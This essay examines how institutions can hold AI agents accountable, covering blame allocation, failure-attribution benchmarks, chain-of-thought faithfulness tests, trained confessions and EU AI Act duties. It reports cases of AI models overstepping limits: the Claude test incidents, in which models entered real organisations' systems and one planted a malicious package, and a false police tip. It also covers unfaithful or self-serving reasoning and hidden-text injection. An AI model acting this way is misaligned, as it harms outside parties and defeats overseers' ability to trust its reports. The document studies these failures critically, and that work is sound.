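Both protocols have one questioner and one respondent. After a joint failure, the questioner also has to ask one agent about another's answer. In Cranefield and Oren's earthquake relief mission, a supply robot delivers late after meeting an unmapped obstacle on a detour. Before asking about the map, the operator asks the robot why it did not take the direct route. It replies that a rescue robot was blocking the road. The operator then asks the rescue robot why it was there, and accepts its answer that it was carrying out a high-priority rescue.

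The supplies were late because a reasonable decision to give way combined with an unsuitable norm on mapping flights. The operator could find this out only by questioning both robots.

Besides changing that norm, the operator sends a large drone with the urgent supplies and orders the mapping drones to fly more often for a week, which requires postponing their maintenance checks. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The operator's supervisor now asks the questions and finds that the operator had not consulted a maintenance technician. A new norm requires consulting one before anyone reduces maintenance.

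The operator had questioned the right robots, but none of their answers led to the person who could have predicted the breakdowns, because that person had no part in the late delivery. To choose a remedy, an institution has to consult those the remedy will affect as well as those involved in the failure.

In another incident, a drone falls when its battery runs down in cold weather. Its battery check had ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The operator changes the check on every drone, though Cranefield and Oren note that perhaps only those from warm countries needed the change. The scenario is invented, and its robots always answer briefly and truthfully. Real agents may give long or false answers, and the longer the chain of questions, the more likely it is that a false answer will misdirect the inquiry.

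### Dividing the blame

Other researchers calculate each agent's share of responsibility for an outcome. Suppose a company's payment agent can pay an invoice only if at least one of two checking agents approves it. Both approve a forged invoice, and the payment agent pays it. The payment agent and either one of the checkers would have been enough to cause the payment.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how crucial a cause was to an effect. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) adapts it to groups by dividing 1 by the size of the smallest responsible group an agent belongs to. Each of the three agents belongs to a responsible pair, so each gets 1/2. The paper criticizes this measure, using an example with the same structure, for ignoring that one agent belongs to both pairs.

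The Shapley value takes account of this. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that economists designed it to divide jointly earned profit fairly among producers, by averaging what each adds to the group. The three agents can join one at a time in six possible orders. In four of them, the group becomes able to pay the invoice when the payment agent joins, and in one each, when one of the two checkers joins. The payment agent's share is therefore 2/3, and each checker's is 1/6.

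Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, use the Shapley value to divide responsibility for road-safety violations. They construct alternative scenarios in which one or more vehicles act differently, and examine how the outcome changes. They apply this method to three cases from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which they recreated in a driving simulator. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops a related approach for systems whose behaviour depends partly on chance.

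The payment agent's share is 2/3 even if company rules required it to pay any approved invoice. A checker's share is 1/6 whether it missed an excellent forgery or was working with the forger. These shares measure how much each agent contributed to the result. They might help divide the cost of compensation, but they are a poor basis for sanctions, because the agent with the largest share may have the best defence.

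### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Such calculations require a model of what each agent could have done, but developers of systems built on language models often have only a long transcript. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could identify from such a transcript which agent caused a failure. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web.

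Three experts identified the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success. The work took about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations. GPT-4o was then given the same task, using three methods of reading the transcripts. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the step where the error occurred was right only 14.2 per cent of the time.

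Newer models do much better. The table compares some results from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) with those of Zhang and colleagues, in per cent. For GPT-4o, it gives the result of the best method in each column.

| Judge | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
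| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 20.4 | 54.3 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues appear, from the percentages in the last three rows, to have used only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones. A different result on one long run would change a score by 3.6 points. Still, the improvement in finding the step is too large to be due to chance, and developers have released stronger models since.

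Zheng and colleagues also found that small models may encode more about a failure than their answers show. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to identify the faulty step. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was right in 47.6 per cent of short runs, while every method of prompting the model was right in at most 14.3 per cent.

A judge can score highly without understanding what went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined three other benchmarks, including Who&When Pro, whose builders inject an error into a run to make it fail. For one of its systems, an agent that plays text games, a simple word-based classifier picked out the faulty step in all 311 runs. The classifier looked at each step in isolation, so it could not have checked whether a step contradicted an earlier one. GPT-4.1, which could read the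 whole run, found 58.8 per cent of the faulty steps.

In that system, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stops right after the injected error. Models trained on the benchmark's labels learned to depend on this and scored almost 100 per cent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, these models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, and in every wrong answer they picked a step after the real error. Models without such training lost at most 9 points. An institution that chose its judge by benchmark score could therefore blame agents for steps that only look like errors.

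Probes may have a similar weakness. In another of the benchmarks, Xu and Gao's probe found 77.8 per cent of injected errors but only 30.9 per cent of natural failures, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5 per cent of the natural failures. The failures in Who&When are natural, so this does not explain away the results of Zheng and colleagues, but it is a reason to test their probes on other data.

Some failures may have no single culprit. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 transcripts, and they disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code. The paper argues that language models have scored badly at attributing failures largely because benchmarks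 accept only one answer, and it reports that models asked several times produce attributions that match different experts' views.

Other benchmarks remove this disagreement before testing begins. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators discussed each case until they all agreed on one agent and one step. But agreement reached through discussion does not show that the other readings were wrong. The experts who wanted a web search first were in effect applying a norm that nobody had given the agents. An institution should settle what the agents were supposed to do before it asks which of them failed.

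### A culprit without a reason

Even a correct attribution doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did. Suppose a planning agent, a search agent and a booking agent arrange a trip, and the customer gets a hotel room for the wrong week. A judge correctly finds that the search agent copied the wrong dates at step 7. The search agent may have misread the page, received an ambiguous instruction from the planner, obeyed hidden text on the hotel's website, or skipped a check to finish sooner. The developer would need to respond differently in each case, but the attribution would be the same.

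Recent methods consider some of the circumstances. *DeFA* (2026) checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at a given step and whether taking it would have led to success. This can show that the agent was unable to do better, which is one kind of excuse, but it doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. The prompt in *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs the judge not to blame agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions also contributed to the failure. This in effect excuses these agents in advance, so whoever wrote the prompt has made a decision that belongs to the institution.

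Causing a failure is also different from breaking a norm. The search agent may have followed every rule it had. But if the booking agent had paid for the right room with another customer's card, the task would have succeeded, and an institution that investigates only failures would miss the theft.

Attribution is most useful for deciding which agent to question first. On the 2026 figures, an institution that sanctioned whichever agent Claude Opus 5 blamed would punish the wrong one in about a third of short runs and a fifth of long ones. Questioning the wrong agent first does much less harm, because that agent can point to another, as the supply robot did. The experts who marked the 289 transcripts also wrote down what the agent should have done at each faulty step, and a judge could do the same. The institution could then ask the search agent why it did not compare the dates with the customer's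 request.

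## Whether the reasons an AI agent gives are the reasons it acted on

If someone asks the search agent why it did not compare the dates, it may reply that the planner had already confirmed them. The institution can check the planner's messages to see whether it did. But even if it did, the search agent may have skipped the comparison for some other reason and cited the planner only because that made a good answer.

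A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any act, so a reason's plausibility is weak evidence that the agent acted on it. An institution can look for an agent's reasons in what the model wrote before acting, in the explanation it gives when asked later, or in a report its developers trained it to give.

### Reasoning written before the act

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. A common way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version:

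1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and chooses, say, B.
2. The researchers pick one of the other options at random, say D. They ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the model now chooses D, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If it does not switch to D, they leave the case out.

The model had preferred B, and the researchers chose D at random, so the hint probably caused the switch to D. If the model argues for D on its merits and never mentions the professor, its stated reasoning leaves out the cause.

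In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers ran such tests with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025.

Other results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training. But the comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which appeals to the model's tendency to agree with people. The review also cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. An institution that stores only the final answer may be discarding the better evidence of the model's reasons.

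Researchers can also cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or rephrase it, and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on that half. According to *Lie to Me*, faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A good result on exam questions therefore does not show that the same model's reasoning about purchases is faithful.

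*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might prompt the model to look for arguments for D, and the model might find good ones that do determine its answer. Its reasoning would then accurately describe how it reached D and omit only why it started looking for those arguments. The paper also argues that searching the text for a mention of the hint can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it.

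That omission may be harmless in an exam, but it matters when an institution has to judge a breach. Suppose hidden text on a supplier's website leads a purchasing agent to look for arguments in favour of that supplier. The agent's reasoning might contain only sound points about price and delivery, but the manager would still want to know about the hidden text.

A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors. *Lie to Me* cites research that found the difficulty of monitoring varies sharply between model families.

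### Later explanations and trained confessions

A model that has to explain an act afterwards can reread the record and infer a likely reason, much as an outsider would. It may also be able to draw on some knowledge of itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites studies by Binder and colleagues and by Anthropic which found that language models have privileged access to some information about themselves, and which offer causal evidence linking self-reports to a model's internal states. So a model's explanation of itself need not be pure invention, but a model with some self-knowledge may still not know why it took step 400 of a long task.

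Developers can also train a model to report on itself. *Split Personality Training* summarises 2025 work in which Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. The training rewarded the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task, so admitting to a broken instruction did not lower the model's reward. The confessions missed few instances of misbehaviour.

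Honest confession depends largely on the separation of rewards, which an institution could undo. If a developer used each confession to train away the conduct it revealed, later versions might learn to confess less as well as misbehave less. An operator that loses money whenever its agent confesses also has a reason to choose an agent that doesn't confess.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to admit factual mistakes in answers to simple questions. This also made them more likely to admit to hidden objectives, which the training never mentioned. One experiment tested whether the effect depends on the truth or on what the model believes. It used hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that the model believed that answer. The wider honesty mostly disappeared when the model was trained to call the correct answer true,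 against its own belief, but most of it returned when the model was trained to call its usual wrong answer true.

Self-reports trained this way seem to track what the agent believes, so they are more useful for some violations than for others. A taxi that knows it is speeding could report it, but a taxi whose map shows an outdated speed limit would honestly report that it had kept to the limit. The authority still needs the camera to find that second kind of violation.

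Training a model to confess changes the weights it uses for its ordinary work, which could in theory make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model does its task. The report then comes from a slightly different system from the one that acted, so its accuracy needs separate testing.

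A confession also tends to establish what the agent did more than why. If an agent reports "I exceeded the spending limit", the manager has less to investigate, but she would still have to ask why it did so.

### The Claude test incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to decide how far to believe the reasons its own models gave. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. Each test asked the model to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration let the model reach the internet.

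The transcripts established what the models had done and whose systems they had entered. Which norm they broke is less obvious, because the prompts set no limits on where to look. But the norm against entering other people's systems without permission applies whatever the prompt says, and at least one of the models recognised it. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", so it could claim ignorance only of the facts.

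In their reasoning, the models gave the excuse that they were in a simulation. This was plausible at first, because the testers had told them there was no internet access. Anthropic largely accepted the excuse in July. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and thought the models' belief in a simulation was arguably reasonable.

On 9 September, Anthropic changed its verdict, attributing the conduct to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in ways that favour what it is already doing. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

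To look beyond what the models said, the researchers reran them from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence. They also inserted questions, as if someone had interrupted the test, and used interpretability tools that turn a model's internal activity into words. The results differ too much between models to support a single conclusion about all of them.

#### Claude Opus 4.7: a false belief about permission

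Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company. It continued, reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had almost the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers interrupted it with questions, it said in 89 per cent of answers that the company was real and in 75 per cent that it had authorisation. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none for a real company's system.

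The researchers tested two predictions that should hold if Opus 4.7 acted because it believed it had permission: evidence that it didn't have permission would stop it, and evidence that the company was real would make no difference.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still used the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established real business | 67% |
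| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A message in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

After the notice, most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. This is what we would expect if the model had acted on its stated reason, and it is better evidence than the model's assurances. The claim does not justify the model's actions, because nobody had given permission, and it excuses them only a little. Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns, even though a single follow-up question was enough to make it give up the claim.

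#### Claude Mythos 5: a belief that evidence did not shift

Mythos 5 said repeatedly that it was in a simulation. If it acted on that belief, signs that it was on the real internet should have made it more cautious. The researchers added such signs just as it was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. An explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route.

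The researchers also showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the transcript. These copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1 per cent of its actions.

That comparison probably overstates the bias. The original model had been told in its prompt that there was no internet, which is a legitimate reason to read an ambiguous output as simulated. Tests of this kind also often include realistic details on purpose. The fresh copies did not have the prompt, and a fairer comparison would give it to them. The reruns with added evidence avoid this problem because the model had the same prompt in all of them.

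The agent's answers to questions shifted in ways that had little to do with the evidence. Soon after committing to the plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of answers, but by the time it published the package it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question and in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7 per cent.

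None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Interpretability tools detected a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated. But the main tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive on its own.

#### Two models that tried to stop

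An unnamed research model spent a long time testing whether its environment was real, and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It too leaned towards the convenient answer. It took 31 per cent of the evidence as a sign that the environment was real, while fresh copies took 66 per cent that way. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped, which the July report counted in its favour. But when the researchers reran it from that point, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. An institution can misjudge an agent's reasons from the record of a single good decision, as it can from the record of a bad one.

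When the researchers told the research model that it had explained away evidence, it at least partly admitted this in every answer. In another set of reruns, they told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target. Much of its recklessness may therefore have come from having no acceptable way to quit.

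The early Opus 4.6 model had a stronger claim of this kind. It accidentally broke its own target, realised that the task was now impossible and tried eight times to end it, but the command did not work. That excuses it for still being in the session but not for entering a stranger's machine, and it never considered in its written reasoning whether it had permission to do so.

### Who judged the models

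Anthropic trained these models, wrote the prompts, shared responsibility for the faulty test and then judged the outcome. A company in that position might prefer to blame a configuration error, which is easier to fix than a model. Between July and September, Anthropic instead shifted toward blaming the models, which makes its later verdict more credible, though no more independent. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for an investigation of at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff.

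The finding of bias is well supported for Mythos 5, because several methods with different weaknesses led to the same conclusion. The evidence that the model's statements were insincere is much weaker. All the main findings concern only seven runs by four models. Language models graded most of the answers, and people could not check all of the grades. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

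Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents, with tasks that no model could complete within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so their conduct in these tests does not establish what they would do to a real system.

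Some of the relevant reasons are the developer's. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was rewarded for accepting failure on tasks with a legitimate obstacle. The other was trained without those tasks and scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake, made on imperfect information.

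*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reviewers judge a choice like this by whether the people involved disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered any warning in writing, not by its outcome. By that standard, the release could have been reasonable even though it turned out badly. The paper also argues that a record provides only answerability until it can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction. Anthropic's reports partly meet this condition, since the company has expanded the training it left out, but the company itself decided to do so.

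Ignorance is harder to use as an excuse in a separate test, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In this evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice, so no misconfiguration had made the testers' description of the environment false. Whether the model had any other excuse would depend on what the testers had told it about the limits of the task. Anthropic published the assessment alongside an independent report, so readers could compare the two judgements.

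### Whether sincerity matters

An institution might decide to check only whether an agent's claims are true, not whether they are sincere. If a taxi reports that its passenger was ill, the hospital's records can show whether that was so. Opus 4.7's claim to have permission was false whatever the model believed.

This reply is more useful for rejecting a bad justification than for confirming a good one, because facts alone can show that a justification fails but not that the agent acted on it. The taxi's passenger was having a heart attack, but the taxi sped without detecting it, so the heart attack was not its reason for speeding.

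If the authority looks only at the hospital's records, it will sometimes waive such a taxi's fine. That may be acceptable when the fine is small, but the records are a poor basis for deciding whether to trust the taxi with more discretion.

Excuses seem to depend more on sincerity, since ignorance is a fact about what the agent believed. But ignorance excuses an agent only if its mistake was reasonable, and an institution can judge this from what the agent had been told and shown. That is enough to find Mythos 5 at fault whether or not it believed it was in a simulation. If it did not, it had no excuse. If it did, the testers' false statement reduces its blame, but it kept that belief despite a great deal of evidence, including signs it had itself noticed.

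The institution would still want to know whether the model weighed the evidence badly or said something it did not believe, because the remedies differ. In the first case, the model needs training on evidence and on when to stop. In the second, its operator has to discount everything else it says, including its account of the next incident.

An agent's sincerity matters most when the evidence would have supported either of two beliefs. Suppose a records program deletes a file after receiving two contradictory instructions about which version of a policy is in force. It could reasonably have believed either instruction, so whether it has an excuse depends on which one it believed. If the only evidence of that is the program's own statement, the institution can honestly conclude only that the matter is undetermined.

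Protest also depends on intention, but the institution can observe much of it, including whether the agent declared its breach publicly and accepted the sanction. It cannot observe whether the agent wanted reform, but it does not need to know that to review the rule. If an activist's program argues that a ban on medical images harms patients, the platform can examine the argument even if the program generated it only to avoid being classed as a troll. The platform would then have reason to refuse the program leniency, but it could still change the rule if the argument is sound.

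### Testing a reason by changing it

Given the reruns, it seems more practical to ask whether an agent would have acted differently without its stated reason than whether it is sincere. Opus 4.7 mostly stopped when the apparent permission disappeared, while Mythos 5 often continued when the signs of a simulation weakened. Software is easier to hold to account than people in this respect, because an authority can repeat an agent's situation fifty times with one fact changed, which it can't do with a human driver.

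The method is limited because the researchers could not reproduce the original environment exactly and did not rerun each incident from the beginning. By the time a rerun starts, the transcript may already contain hours of harmful activity, which encourages more of it, so the result can reflect that earlier activity as well as the influence of a reason. When the researchers inserted a reminder of the task's scope immediately before the next action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns. With three turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped in only 40 per cent.

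These tests also require access to the models and the full transcripts. Anthropic had this access, but a traffic authority does not. A taxi company could test its own software but report only the flattering results. The authority would therefore need the right to choose which facts to change, and someone independent to run the tests.

### Verdicts that hold without the agent's word

Some findings do not depend on the agent's stated reasons at all, whereas others depend on them heavily.

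| Finding | Best evidence | Need for the agent's own statements |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a norm | Independent records of its conduct | None |
| Someone is owed a repair or compensation | The harm and who caused it | None |
| The stated justification is false | Facts from outside the agent | Only to know what it claimed |
| A mistake was reasonable | What others had told the agent and what it had seen | Little |
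| The agent acted on the reason it gave | Reruns with that reason removed | Some |
| A mistake or protest was sincere | Consistency between statements and conduct | A great deal |

The table is a reason to prefer records that are easy to collect over eloquent ones. To judge whether a mistake was reasonable, an institution needs the prompt, the version of the rules and the messages the agent received, none of which the agent has to write.

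An incident in Philadelphia shows how much can be decided without a reliable reason. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

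The police did not need to know the model's reasons to conclude that the tip was false, that companies must prevent such submissions, or that the cases involve grieving families. Anthropic owed the police prompt notification regardless of those reasons.

It is harder to say how the model should change. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such incidents by what the model did, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction to reach data. It judges them much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Fortune reports that Anthropic describes most of the conduct as "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

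Haiku 4.5 might have persisted because it treated the police form as a harmless example, failed to consider that anyone would read it, or understood the risk and put the task first. Rerunning the model with a clear warning that detectives read every tip would help distinguish these explanations. If the warning stopped it, the model probably lacked information, but if it sent the tip anyway, better information would not be enough. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

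## What laws and governance frameworks for AI agents require

The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic chose to tell them. A law can remove that choice by specifying what a company must record, whom it must tell and how soon. The European Union's AI Act does this for some AI systems. It requires companies to log events, report serious incidents and explain certain decisions, but not to record why an agent broke a rule.

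Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to screen applications for nursing posts and requires a staff member to approve every rejection. One night the agent rejects an applicant without asking anyone. It may have skipped the approval to clear a backlog, or the approval page may have been down when replies were due by midnight. The hospital needs to know which happened so it can decide whether to correct the agent or repair the page.

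### Logs under the EU AI Act

The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses in Annex III of the Act, so the hospital's agent is high-risk. Annex I adds AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

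Many agents fall outside these duties. A purchasing agent that orders a compressor is not high-risk just because it can spend 7,400 euros. Vehicles, including driverless taxis, belong to a group of products with their own legislation. For most purposes the Act does not apply to this group directly, according to a recital to the 2026 amendment (Council of the European Union, 2026). The laws for each sector will eventually contain corresponding requirements, including one on logging.

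Article 12 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes in the system, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The only fixed list of contents applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, but the article does not require them to record reasons.

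The hospital's log might therefore show that the agent rejected an applicant at 23:52 without prior approval. Article 12 allows the provider to log the agent's reasoning too, but probably does not require it.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer. Each must keep only the logs under its own control, which could leave a gap in the record when several agents work together. If the hospital's agent asked another company's agent to check the applicant's nursing licence, the record of that check might be held by a company with no duty to keep it.

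The European Commission's *Article 26* page also says deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. It recommends documenting who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A hospital that followed this advice would have a record of how its staff responded to the rejection, but not of why the agent made that decision alone.

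None of these duties applies yet. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights. The agent's breach of the hospital's own rule would count only if it also had one of these effects, for instance if the rejection broke EU law against discrimination.

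According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if a complete one follows.

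The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives several aims for this duty, including an early warning system and clear accountability for providers and, to some extent, users. But the duty to report depends on causation, and the agent caused the rejection whether it ignored the approval page or could not load it. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action, and it can hardly choose the right correction without finding out which happened. Article 73 gives the provider a motive to look for the agent's reasons, but no duty to record them in any particular form.

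One of its rules would help anyone testing a stated reason. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Rerunning an agent with one fact changed is informative only if the version that acted still exists, and a provider that modified the agent while looking for the fault could destroy that evidence.

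The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. These may include a product recall, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Which authority is in charge depends on who built the system. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises agents that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities supervise agents that one company builds on another's model, as well as outside deployers such as the hospital. A single incident could therefore have two account-takers, one for the provider and one for the hospital.

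A company's reasons can affect its penalty. Article 99 requires authorities setting a fine to consider, among other things, whether the infringement was intentional or negligent and what the company did to reduce the harm. A hospital that had tested its approval page every week would be in a better position than one that knew the page often failed. The Act has no equivalent rule for the agent's reasons, and no procedure for recording that an agent broke a norm with good cause.

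### The right to an explanation

Article 86 comes closest to a right to reasons. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people may demand an explanation from a deployer that based a decision about them on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

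The rejected nurse could use this right to learn that the agent had marked her down for a two-year gap in her employment. The hospital would also have to tell her that the agent had acted without a human reviewer, because the right covers the agent's role in the procedure. It would not have to tell her why the agent skipped the review. Article 86 entitles her to the reasons for a decision about her, but not to the reason the agent broke a rule while making it.

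According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15*, the right does not cover safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It is also subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a machine makes alone. AlgoSoc describes an opinion in which an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, read the GDPR as requiring an explanation of both the method and the reasons for a particular result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A plausible account of how such decisions usually work would not meet that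 standard. The hospital's agent may have given the applicant this right by skipping the human review, because that turned a supervised decision into an automated one.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. That seems the right test, because if the nurse learned only that the agent had considered "her profile as a whole", she would not know to point out that she had spent the two years caring for a parent.

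It is uncertain whether Articles 73 and 86 already have much effect. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and both articles are in Chapter IX, so *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the first of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 against the deployer before then.

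### Guidance on agents

Guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deploying it, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. One way to keep people accountable is to require human approval at significant checkpoints.

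Such an approval works like a release given in advance. If a manager permitted the hospital's agent to skip the usual review at 23:50, skipping it would not be a breach. The framework is voluntary, so it imposes no sanctions that an institution could waive.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote industry standards and open protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. A reliable identity would show whose agent checked the nurse's licence, which people need to know before they can question that company, but it would not show why the agent gave its answer.

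NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 cover how an organisation manages AI. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe the NIST framework as a set of functions for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 as requirements for a management system. They argue that neither these frameworks nor the EU AI Act prescribes a unified way to govern agents while they run.

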